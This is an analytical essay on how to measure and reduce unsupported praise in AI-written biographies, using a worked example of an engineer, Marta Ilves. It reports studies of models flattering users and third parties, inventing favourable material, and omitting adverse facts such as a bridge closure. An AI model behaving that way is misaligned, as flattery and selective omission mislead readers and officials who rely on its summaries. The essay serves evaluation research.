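Ilves's biography has six sentences and three unsupported compliments ("visionary", "tireless dedication" and "lasting legacy"), so it scores 3/6 = 0.5 for unsupported praise. It contains no criticism, so it scores 0 for unsupported blame. One of its five factual claims is wrong, for an error rate of 1/5 = 0.2. It keeps the one clearly favourable fact in the notes, the prize, and omits the one adverse fact, the bridge closure, so the retention gap is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible.

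Correcting the biography one fault at a time changes one score at a time:

| Version | Unsupported praise | Unsupported blame | Factual error rate | Retention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "40" corrected to "14" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsupported compliments also removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge closure also added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blame score helps distinguish flattery from general editorialising. If a model adds as much unsupported criticism as praise, calling it flattering would be misleading.

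Counting per sentence is simple, but the score depends on sentence length. Splitting the second sentence of Ilves's biography in two would lower the praise score from 0.50 to 0.43 without removing a compliment. When models write in different styles, the evaluator should also report unsupported compliments per 100 words, which is 5.8 for this 52-word biography.

The retention gap is very coarse for a single short biography. If the notes hold one favourable and one adverse fact, the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the evaluator needs longer notes or many biographies. If the notes held ten favourable facts and four adverse ones, and a biography kept six and one of them, the gap would be 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Comparing shares accounts for length, because a short biography has to drop facts of both kinds, but it ignores importance, and a fair writer might well keep a national prize and drop four parking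 fines.

Some facts appear only in softened form. "One of her bridges later needed attention" alludes to the closure, but the reader doesn't learn that the design was at fault. A strict evaluator would count the closure as omitted.

Claims that the notes neither support nor contradict need a separate count. If the model had written that Ilves grew up on a farm, the claim would not count as a mistake in the error rate, but it should not count as correct either. In Renze's audit of an AI-written autobiography, unsupported scenes were far more common than contradicted ones.

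### Rules for difficult claims

Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, wrote unusually detailed rules for deciding when a word is promotional. They studied 11 adjectives about novelty in summaries of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. An annotator first checks whether the adjective makes a positive judgement. "First" in "first step", for example, does not. If the adjective does, an exaggerated word such as "revolutionary" automatically counts as hype. A milder word counts if the sentence would mean much the same without it, but not if the sentence gives a reason for it, for example by calling a study innovative because nobody has examined the question before. The other rules cover amplifiers such as "truly", strings of promotional adjectives, and the tone of the whole sentence.

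Three researchers applied the rules to 550 sentences and disagreed about 119 of them. Cohen's kappa for each pair of researchers was between 0.60 and 0.78. They then discussed the disagreements, resolved 106 of them and discarded the other 13 sentences, which raised kappa to between 0.94 and 0.98. The kappa values from before the discussion are a better guide to how consistently people would label new text, because the later values reflect the consensus reached by discussing these sentences.

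Two of these rules would be useful for biographies: asking whether a word makes a positive judgement and what the sentence loses without it. The automatic rule would not suit a measure of support, because it flags "revolutionary" regardless of the evidence. Batalo and colleagues describe penicillin as revolutionary because infections such as pneumonia had no effective treatment before it. A source that reported this would justify the word. They also point out that a true claim can still be promotional, because it imposes a judgement on the reader. That is a reasonable objection to a writer's style, but it doesn't mean the praise lacks support.

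For example, Ilves's prize justifies "award-winning", but the word is redundant because the biography has already mentioned the prize, and Wikipedia's guideline on "words to watch" lists it as puffery. An evaluator who counted it would raise the praise score from 0.5 to 0.67. The evidence also has to match the strength of the compliment, so one county prize would not justify "internationally acclaimed".

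Most readers would agree that Albert Einstein was a great physicist, but notes that give only his birthplace and jobs do not support the claim. For famous people, the evaluator can either count certain reference works as part of the source or use only the notes and mark such claims as unsupported, even though that looks odd. Deciding case by case would be worse, because it would hold obscure people's biographies to a stricter standard than famous people's.

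*Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia* (Bertsch and Bethard, 2021) describes Wikipedia's policy as allowing praise that is properly attributed and reflects a consensus of reputable sources. Its example is a sentence reporting that *Time* magazine called Bob Dylan a "master poet". The praise would count as attributed if the source contained that description.

The source may be biased. Suppose Ilves's notes include a eulogy in which her daughter calls her a visionary. "Her daughter called her a visionary" reports this fairly, while "She was a visionary" presents the daughter's opinion as the biographer's. Both claims get the label "attributed" because the praise comes from the source. The evaluator should therefore keep a separate count of compliments repeated without attribution. Otherwise a model could copy all the praise from a press release and still score zero for unsupported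 praise. An invented attribution, such as "Her colleagues called her a visionary", would count as both unsupported praise and an unverified fact.

Claims of significance can praise someone without any evaluative adjective. A search for words like "visionary" would miss the compliment in "Her bridges changed the way the county thought about its rivers." One workable rule is to treat a claim of influence as factual if the evaluator can say what record would settle it. Under this rule, "Two other counties copied her design" is factual and the sentence about the rivers is evaluative.

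People will still disagree about implied praise. In the study by Imamovic and colleagues, an experienced linguist and one student thought "We have knowledge" expressed an evaluation, while another student took it as a plain fact. An evaluator could therefore report two praise scores, one for explicit compliments and one that also includes implied praise.

### What existing tools can detect

The quickest tool is a word-scoring program such as VADER. In Ilves's biography, it would probably count "won" and "prize" in her favour and "died" against her, although all three words report facts. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) gives a similar warning. Sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral report of a death from hostile wording about a neutral subject. (NPOV stands for neutral point of view, Wikipedia's policy against slanted writing.)

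Lists of promotional words have the same weakness. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, studied them for *Tone Check*, a feature that prompts people to revise promotional wording. It found that 56% of inexperienced editors' additions contained a listed word. Other editors reverted 22% of those additions, compared with about 15% of additions without such a word. Editors may miss some puffery or revert an addition for another reason, but a listed word alone seems to be weak evidence of a problem.

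Appraisal theory, from linguistics, gives human annotators a more precise vocabulary for three aspects of evaluative language: the attitude a text expresses, how strongly it does so, and how it deals with other people's views. The theory divides attitudes into affect (feelings), judgement (of people's character and behaviour) and appreciation (of things). "Visionary" and "tireless dedication" are judgement. "Lasting legacy" directly expresses appreciation, but it also implies a judgement of Ilves. These categories help annotators identify what a phrase evaluates and whose opinion it is, but they do not cover whether any evidence supports it.

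The theory is hard to apply consistently. Imamovic and colleagues measured agreement among students with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For judgement, the category that matters most in a biography, alpha ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 depending on the subject of the talks. None of the students was a native English speaker, and they did not discuss their labels in pairs, so experienced annotators would probably do better. Batalo and colleagues' annotators agreed more, perhaps because they only had to decide whether a given adjective was promotional.

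Researchers have also built or tested automatic detectors. Besides the studies by Bertsch and Bethard, Batalo and colleagues, and Imamovic and colleagues, there are four main sources of results:

- Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) reports tests of four models on whole articles. ("Peacock" is Wikipedia editors' word for puffery.)
- Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked general-purpose models to recognise edits that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as biased.
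- *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a classifier that highlights subjective sentences in news articles.
- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, used LLM judges to compare model-written articles with Wikipedia's.

The table gives their results. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect tool, combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of target items that the tool finds).

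| Tool | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertsch and Bethard: words only | Find puffery in sentences | F1 0.73 |
| Bertsch and Bethard: words and citation positions | Find puffery in sentences | F1 0.96 |
| Wikimedia Foundation: four models | Find puffery in articles | 53% to 62% accuracy |
| Batalo and colleagues: fine-tuned BERT | Decide whether an adjective is hype | 86% accuracy |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues: best prompt | Tell biased edits from neutral ones | 64% accuracy |
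| Imamovic and colleagues: Qwen3 | Decide whether a sentence is evaluative | F1 0.79 |
| *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* | Find subjective English sentences | F1 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choose the better of two articles on one criterion | 84% agreement with people |

None of these tools checks whether the facts in a source justify a compliment. In an example from the Wikimedia Foundation's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025), the foundation's tone detector flagged "this is a great example of work" with a probability of 0.88. The detector had received the old and new wording but no source, so it could not account for how good the work was.

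The scores also depend heavily on the test. Bertsch and Bethard started with 284 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged as puffery and needed clean sentences for comparison. Random sentences from the same articles often contained puffery that nobody had tagged. When they used sentences from random articles instead, the detector learned to associate topics such as schools and films with puffery. They settled on sentences from articles on similar topics and kept 57 of the 568 sentences for testing, so each test sentence changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points.

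The detector's best score relied on knowing where citations appeared in a sentence. This helps on Wikipedia, where a citation often means that a source supports the praise. A biography written from pasted notes usually has no citations, so the lower F1 of 0.73 is a better guide to how the detector would perform there. The researchers also warn that an irrelevant citation could fool the version that uses citation positions.

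A detector that works fairly well on a balanced test can be nearly useless when puffery is rare. The words-only detector found 85% of the puffery, and 63% of the sentences it flagged were really puffery. If half the test sentences were clean, it must have flagged about half of the clean ones too. In general:

precision = (puffery rate × recall) / (puffery rate × recall + clean rate × false alarm rate)

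If only 5% of sentences were puffery, the words-only detector's precision would be (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.50), or about 8%. The version with citations would have a precision of about 44%. An evaluator who used the words-only detector might conclude that half of a model's sentences were puffery when none were. The Wikimedia Foundation's developers expect a similar problem, because half of their test examples contained puffery and they expect a much lower share in real edits.

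The human baseline in Batalo and colleagues' study was a researcher who had not seen their rules. The researcher was right 82% of the time, slightly less often than the fine-tuned model, but the test contained only about 108 sentences, so the model got about four more right. Always answering "hype" would have scored 73%. Six of the eight promotional uses the researcher missed involved the word "latest", so one ambiguous word caused much of the disagreement.

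Labels may not transfer well between languages or kinds of document. Tone Check's model supports 17 languages, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* proposes collecting about 1,000 labelled samples for each new one, partly because each Wikipedia has its own rules about biased language. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* advises against using neutrality detectors to compare Wikipedia with outside text without further testing, since they may mistake a difference in style for one in tone. A detector trained on encyclopedia articles could misjudge an obituary in the same way.

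Wang and colleagues come closest to scoring neutrality and facts separately on a large scale. They had AI research agents write articles on the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed a quality review. An LLM judge chose the better article on each of 39 criteria, including several for neutrality, and a separate process checked the facts. An agent using GPT-5 won 54% of the neutrality comparisons but covered 21% of Wikipedia's facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent covered 31%, more than any other, but won 26% of the neutrality comparisons. A single combined score would have hidden this difference. Because the judge had to choose a winner each time, the results don't measure how much praise either article contained.

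### Calibrating an LLM judge

An LLM judge is the most practical tool for labelling support, because it can read the notes and the biography together. But the four judges that Vlahos and colleagues used on Grokipedia disagreed a great deal. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models can also err in opposite directions. ChatGPT 3.5, given no examples, called 83% of edits biased when only half were, while Mistral-Medium tended to call biased edits neutral. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator can't assume that a judge's mistakes cancel out.

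The models also had trouble with attribution. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged the sentence as biased because it took the word as the writer's own opinion. A judge that made the same mistake with praise would label a fairly reported eulogy as unsupported.

Giving a judge more instructions does not always help. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) argues that LLMs are well suited to finding subjective language because they can follow specific annotation guidelines. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found that including the text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference to accuracy.

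Judges may do better if they answer simpler questions one at a time. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) had models classify how news articles portrayed people and other named entities. Its system chose the right broad role (protagonist, antagonist or innocent) 89.4% of the time, but chose the exact detailed role only 34.5% of the time. In development tests, choosing the broad role first raised the best score for exact matches from 35% to 44%. Asking for a justification did not improve accuracy. A judge of biographies could first decide whether a clause is evaluative, then whether it is positive, then whether the source contains the claim, and then whether the facts justify it.

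The evaluator should then calibrate the judge against people. At least two people label a sample of claims independently, so that their agreement is known, and discuss the disputed ones to settle on reference labels. Comparing the judge's labels with these gives its recall and its false alarm rate. A standard correction then estimates the true share of unsupported claims:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

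Suppose a judge flags 80% of the unsupported compliments and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If it flags 40% of one model's compliments, the corrected estimate of the unsupported share is (0.40 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 38%. If it flags 20% of another model's compliments, the estimate is 8%. The correction lowers the second model's rate from half of the first model's to about a fifth.

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the sample as in the rest of the text. A judge could be more lenient towards one model's style, so the sample should include text from every model being compared. It should also be reasonably large and varied. Wang and colleagues' agreement figures of 72% to 84% for six judges came from 390 judgements about only ten pairs of articles.

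Calibration can't settle questions on which people disagree. If one annotator thinks that 14 bridges justify "lasting legacy" and another doesn't, the praise score for Ilves's biography is 0.33 or 0.5, depending on the annotator. Reporting both figures is more honest than treating either annotator as correct.

### Controls

A score of 0.5 unsupported compliments per sentence is hard to interpret without a human baseline. The most useful control is to give several human writers the same notes, genre and length limit as the model, and forbid them to use AI. Annotators then label all the biographies without knowing who wrote them. If the human writers averaged 0.2 and the model 0.5, the model's excess would be 0.3. The comparison would also show whether people keep more adverse facts than the model does. The baseline depends on which writers are chosen, since a journalist would probably write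 more plainly than a publicist.

Wikipedia's reviewed articles cannot fully replace this control because Wang and colleagues' agents searched for their own sources. A difference in tone could come from which sources they found as well as from how they wrote.

A second control changes only the subject's name. If "Martin Ilves" receives more unsupported praise than "Marta Ilves" from otherwise identical notes, the evidence cannot explain the difference. Unfamiliar names work best, because a famous one may lead the model to add details from its training data.

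Names can influence the judge as well as the writer. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, such as one saying that somebody "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They chose sentences in which changing the name would not create a falsehood. Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards the named person as positive, neutral or negative, in six languages. The researchers measured each sentence's inconsistency by its entropy:

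inconsistency = −Σ p × log p

Here *p* is the share of names that receive each label. Inconsistency is 0 if every name gets the same label and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if half get "positive" and half get "neutral". On average, every model was inconsistent in every language, and larger models showed stronger political biases. Replacing the politicians' names with plausible fictional ones reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases.

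An evaluator should replace the subject's name in both the notes and the biography before showing them to a judge. This won't fully disguise a famous person, because a judge can recognise a president from the dates and events.

Another control adds or removes one fact. The evaluator asks for biographies from two versions of Ilves's notes, one with the bridge closure and one without, and compares the unsupported praise. Individual drafts vary, so the evaluator needs several from each version. If the praise falls when the notes include the closure, the model is at least responding to the evidence. If it stays the same, a more serious fact, such as a collapse that injured people, would be a stronger test. If the model called Ilves a visionary just as often after that change, it would be using the word with little regard for her work.

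The evaluator can also remove the prize. "Award-winning" should then disappear from the biography, and if it doesn't, it becomes unsupported praise.

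## Whether unsupported praise does harm, and what reduces it

Calling a dead engineer like Marta Ilves a visionary arguably does no harm. Readers expect obituaries to be kind and discount the praise. Courtesy is a fair default towards a real person who cannot reply. If Ilves's daughter wants a tribute to read at the funeral, a list of dates and bridges would be a poor response.

This defence works best when readers know who is speaking. Mourners know that a daughter chose the words, and can discount them. The defence works less well when the same compliment appears in a neutral voice, as in an encyclopedia entry or a chatbot's answer to a stranger. Praise also tends to displace facts that some readers need. A biography that mentions Ilves's "lasting legacy" but omits the design fault would badly serve an official deciding which of her remaining bridges to inspect first.

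### What readers make of praise

There is some evidence that people don't fully discount machine praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers affected people's trust and judgements even when they recognised it as insincere, and other work suggesting that people rarely suspect an AI of having a motive for its praise. That research concerns praise of the reader. The closest evidence about praise of something else is the shopping experiment by Alessa and colleagues, in which summaries that made reviews sound more positive made people more willing to buy.

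If readers do learn to discount praise, they will discount deserved praise too. Suppose one engineer in ten is a visionary, and a careful writer uses the word for 60% of the visionaries and 2% of the others. A reader who sees the word can then be 77% sure it is deserved. If a model uses it for 70% of the visionaries and 50% of the others, the reader can be only 13% sure, compared with 10% before seeing the word.

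These numbers are invented, but models' praise of users does vary surprisingly little with merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user's contribution warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose about 200-fold on their scale, while GPT-5.4's praise rose about fourfold. The 200-fold figure depends on a formula they fitted to their own judgements, so it is not a precise measure of merit. But even the lowest group received a fair amount of praise.

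Unsupported praise can also acquire a source after it is published. Suppose a model-generated draft of an encyclopedia article describes Ilves as a visionary, and no editor removes the word. A biography generated by a second model can then cite the encyclopedia, and an evaluator who accepts encyclopedias as sources would label the praise "attributed". This is plausible, since Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of a sample of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 involved AI, but nobody seems to have traced an actual case.

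### Unequal compliments

Models may also do harm by praising some people differently from others. Most research on this distinguishes agentic language, which describes someone as leading, achieving or acting independently, from communal language, which describes someone as warm or helpful. Both can be complimentary, but research on hiring suggests that agentic descriptions help applicants more.

In an early study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) also compared the praise with its source. They made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies and had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, write reference letters from them. ChatGPT's letters for men were more positive and more agentic. ChatGPT described one man as "a standout in the industry" and a woman with the same career as "great to work with".

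Wan and colleagues then used a program that judges whether one text implies another to find sentences in the letters that the biography did not support. Compared with the letters as a whole, these sentences were more often positive in ChatGPT's letters for men and less often agentic in its letters for women. They concluded that models amplify gender bias when they invent material.

Their tests support that conclusion less well than they suggest. For men's letters, they tested only whether the added sentences were more positive and agentic, and for women's, only whether they were less so. Where they found no such effect in ChatGPT's letters, they report p-values of 1.00. In a one-sided test, that means the difference ran strongly the other way, so the added sentences were apparently more positive in women's letters too, and less agentic in men's too.

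This reading weakens the finding about gender but makes the study more useful as evidence of third-party flattery. The sentences ChatGPT added to its source were more positive than the rest of the letter, whoever the letter was about. However, the added sentences could include invented facts as well as compliments, and a reference letter is supposed to be favourable.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, extended the work to biographies and professor reviews. They sent 5,400 requests to ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, giving little more than a name, gender, race, and occupation or department. The models generally used more agentic language for men than for women, and ChatGPT and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black female professors. Wan and Chang also replaced the 2023 study's agency classifier, which was right 66% of the time on their test, with one that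 was right 92% of the time.

They report that models were more biased than human writers, but the comparison is loose. They could not find a large public collection of human reference letters, so they used model-written letters from the 2023 study. The human-written biographies also described different people than the models did.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, and two newer studies found smaller gaps. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 classifier to career plans that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for fictional students. With a neutral prompt, 61% of sentences about men and 59% of those about women were agentic, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to follow gender stereotypes, the figure for women fell to 29%.

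For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026), Mao, Glenn and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.0 write 30 pairs of letters for surgical training applicants named Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.1% of the letters for both. Three of 30 measures of style differed significantly, though one or two would be expected to by chance, and none of the three differed when the researchers repeated the test with the name Alex. With only 30 pairs, they could have missed small differences. The letters were also highly positive for both sexes, averaging about 97 out of 99 for positive tone. If human letters score much lower, a selection committee will learn less from ChatGPT's praise than from a professor's.

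Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a model's slant affects what people write. They had 123 students write career plans alone, with a neutral chatbot or with a stereotyping one. Men's plans were more agentic than women's by 12 percentage points when students wrote alone, 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 24 points with the stereotyping one. Each condition had only about 40 students, and some may have pasted in the chatbot's sentences, but the students did not simply discount the slant.

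### When a summary affects a decision

Unsupported praise can do more harm when somebody uses the text to decide what happens to its subject. The best example is in social care, where a favourable description can lead to a person getting less help. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people in London, made male and female versions of each, and had several models summarise them.

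Llama 3 treated the male and female versions of each record alike on every measure, but Google's Gemma did not. It summarised one man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while it described a woman with the same record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Gemma used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, and its summaries of women were more positive on both of Rickman's sentiment measures. It also used about 4% fewer words for physical health problems in women's summaries.

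Invented diagnoses were very rare, so Rickman attributes the difference mainly to omission, which a check for false statements would have missed. Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care as a result, and an in-person assessment might correct the impression. But people who decide how urgently somebody needs help do read such summaries, and one that calls a person who needs a carer "independent" could mislead them.

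In a hiring study, *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had to report the applicant's experience in three sentences, then assess in a fourth how well it suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The assessment usually didn't either, but occasionally it changed a lot. For example, Llama credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another.

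The researchers then had models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the scores for the same résumé under eight different names differed by at least two points.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the assessment | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The assessments did not consistently favour any race or gender. Most of the largest differences arose for résumés where the model's wording also varied a lot between two runs with the same name. The harm is more like random error than prejudice, because an applicant's score can depend on which adjectives the model happens to choose. Keeping the facts beside the assessment removed most of the extra variation. No human recruiters took part, and people might be less sensitive to wording than the models were.

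In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) consulted human resources staff, whose preferences supported using measures such as positivity and subjectivity to compare résumé summaries. Up to 20% of the study's statistical tests showed a difference between races, and up to 3% showed one between genders. These are percentages of tests, so they do not show how many applicants received a noticeably different summary.

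### Asking for less praise

The cheapest remedy is a better request. For Ilves, a user could ask for an encyclopedia entry that draws only on the notes, includes no judgement of her unless the notes contain one, and mentions any serious failures. A good answer would be:

> Marta Ilves (1951–2020) was a civil engineer. She worked for a county roads department from 1975 to 2011 and designed 14 small bridges, one of which closed in 1998 because of a design fault. She won a county prize in 1989.

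Text written under such instructions reads like a form, which would be wrong for a funeral. Nobody seems to have measured how well the instructions work for biographies. Nghiem and colleagues told their models to base the first three sentences only on the résumé, and a fact-checking program judged those sentences well supported. But they did not test a prompt without that rule, so the models might have done as well without it.

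Not asking for an opinion may also help. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to a user's message, excessive praise rose from 7% to 15% of GPT-5.4's responses and from 20% to 38% of Qwen's. A request to explain what made Ilves remarkable would probably have a similar effect, since its wording implies that she was.

Asking models in general terms to be fair is less reliable. Wan and Chang added a sentence to their requests that told the models to show no bias in language agency across gender or race. The table gives their overall bias score, which measures how much the balance of agentic and communal sentences varies between groups, with 0 meaning no variation.

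| Model | Biographies: before, after | Professor reviews: before, after | Reference letters: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51, 30 | 25, 38 | 28, 39 |
| Mistral | 51, 25 | 49, 79 | 38, 67 |
| Llama 3 | 37, 59 | 93, 14 | 40, 29 |

The instruction made the bias worse in five of the nine cases. This may be partly because a model writing one biography does not have the others, so it cannot check that it is treating people alike. "Include no judgement that is not in the notes" is easier to follow because the model has the notes. The literature review in *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of bias in peer review, also describes fairness instructions as brittle and their effects as often superficial.

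### Attribution, training data and editorial rules

A stricter rule would require a named source for every judgement. "A visionary in her field" would have to become "her colleague called her a visionary" or be cut. Knowing who gave the praise would let readers discount it, which is why a funeral tribute is harmless.

How well the rule works depends on how well compliance is checked. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for tying generated text to evidence, describes several ways to measure attribution. Some count the words that a text shares with its source. A biography of Ilves could score well on these while containing an unsupported "visionary", because one added word hardly changes the overlap. Methods that test whether the source implies each sentence are better for detecting unsupported praise.

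Attribution also has drawbacks. It makes short texts clumsy and may lead a model to invent an admiring colleague. A model could also follow the rule while quoting only the subject's friends, so an evaluator would still need to check whether unfavorable facts were left out.

Developers could instead correct the preference data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for vagueness and jargon, though this did not reduce their reward models' errors on sycophancy. For praise, the new comparisons should vary the evidence as well as the compliment. A version that says "award-winning" should be preferred to a plain one if the notes mention a prize, but not otherwise. If the plain version were always preferred, the reward model would learn to penalize compliments in general. Correcting the data would help users who never think about their prompts, but only developers can do it, and someone has to decide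 which compliments the facts justify.

Publishers can also refuse model-generated text. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia community prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from other Wikipedias. The community holds that model-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, an objection broader than flattery. In 2023 it had considered a ban too harsh because some editors found the tools useful.

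A ban on model-written text doesn't require anyone to measure praise, which helps when people disagree about phrases like "lasting legacy". But it excludes accurate, plain drafts, and it depends on detecting such text. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text that carries a chatbot's metadata, though retyping the text would presumably avoid the warning. Wikipedia's ban doesn't apply to other sites, so Grokipedia can still publish articles by Grok. There is no good estimate yet of how much puffery the ban has kept out.

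### Whether training against sycophancy would help

Developers already train models not to flatter users, but nobody seems to have tested whether this training also makes models more restrained in describing other people.

Training a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes probably won't do much to reduce unsupported praise in Ilves's biography. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reported that agreement and praise have largely separate representations inside a model, and a user who supplies notes has made no mistake for the model to correct.

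Training against excessive praise of users is more promising. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most of this praise was for users' work, such as an argument or an answer, rather than for their character or effort. Telling a user that their ordinary argument is unusually nuanced is quite similar to telling a reader that an ordinary bridge was ahead of its time. A model that learned to judge users' work more soberly might therefore judge other people's work more soberly too.

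A model trained not to flatter might learn only to stop flattering the person it is talking to. Deas and McKeown found that assistants called nearly every user warm but were much less generous about an unnamed author, so models can treat the two differently. To test this, a developer could give the same notes about strangers to versions of a model from before and after such training, then count the unsupported compliments each one writes.

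### Removing too much

Any of these remedies can go too far. The measure that Vennemeyer and colleagues use counts only praise above the warranted amount, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score. That is fine for studying flattery, but a developer who trained a model on it would also need to penalise the opposite failure:

shortfall = max(0, warranted praise − observed praise)

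Wan and Chang's fairness instruction overcorrected for unequal praise. Before they added it, ChatGPT's reviews of White professors were more agentic for men than for women by 5.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the reviews were more agentic for women by 16.8 points.

Editing can also change too much. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make biased Wikipedia sentences neutral with as few changes as possible. It removed 79% of the words that human editors had removed, but it also made many changes that they had not. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Each addition could introduce an error, so someone has to check it. Readers may not mind the extra changes, because crowdworkers rated GPT-4's versions as more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time, though smoother grammar may explain some of that preference.

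A test of edits that remove unsupported praise should also check whether they keep the facts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses an LLM judge to decide whether a rewrite fixes the specific problem in a sentence, and to score separately how well it preserves the facts. Rewrites that are more than 98% identical to the original fail automatically, so that a system gets no credit for leaving the text unchanged. In biographies, that rule could fail good edits, because the right correction to a long sentence may be to delete one word.

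Deleting "visionary" corrects Ilves's biography, but deleting the county prize as well would go too far. The bridge closure belongs in the biography, but opening with it would give one fault more weight than thirty-six years of work. A model trying to sound balanced might also write that "some questioned her judgement", but nobody in the notes did, so the criticism would be as unsupported as "visionary".
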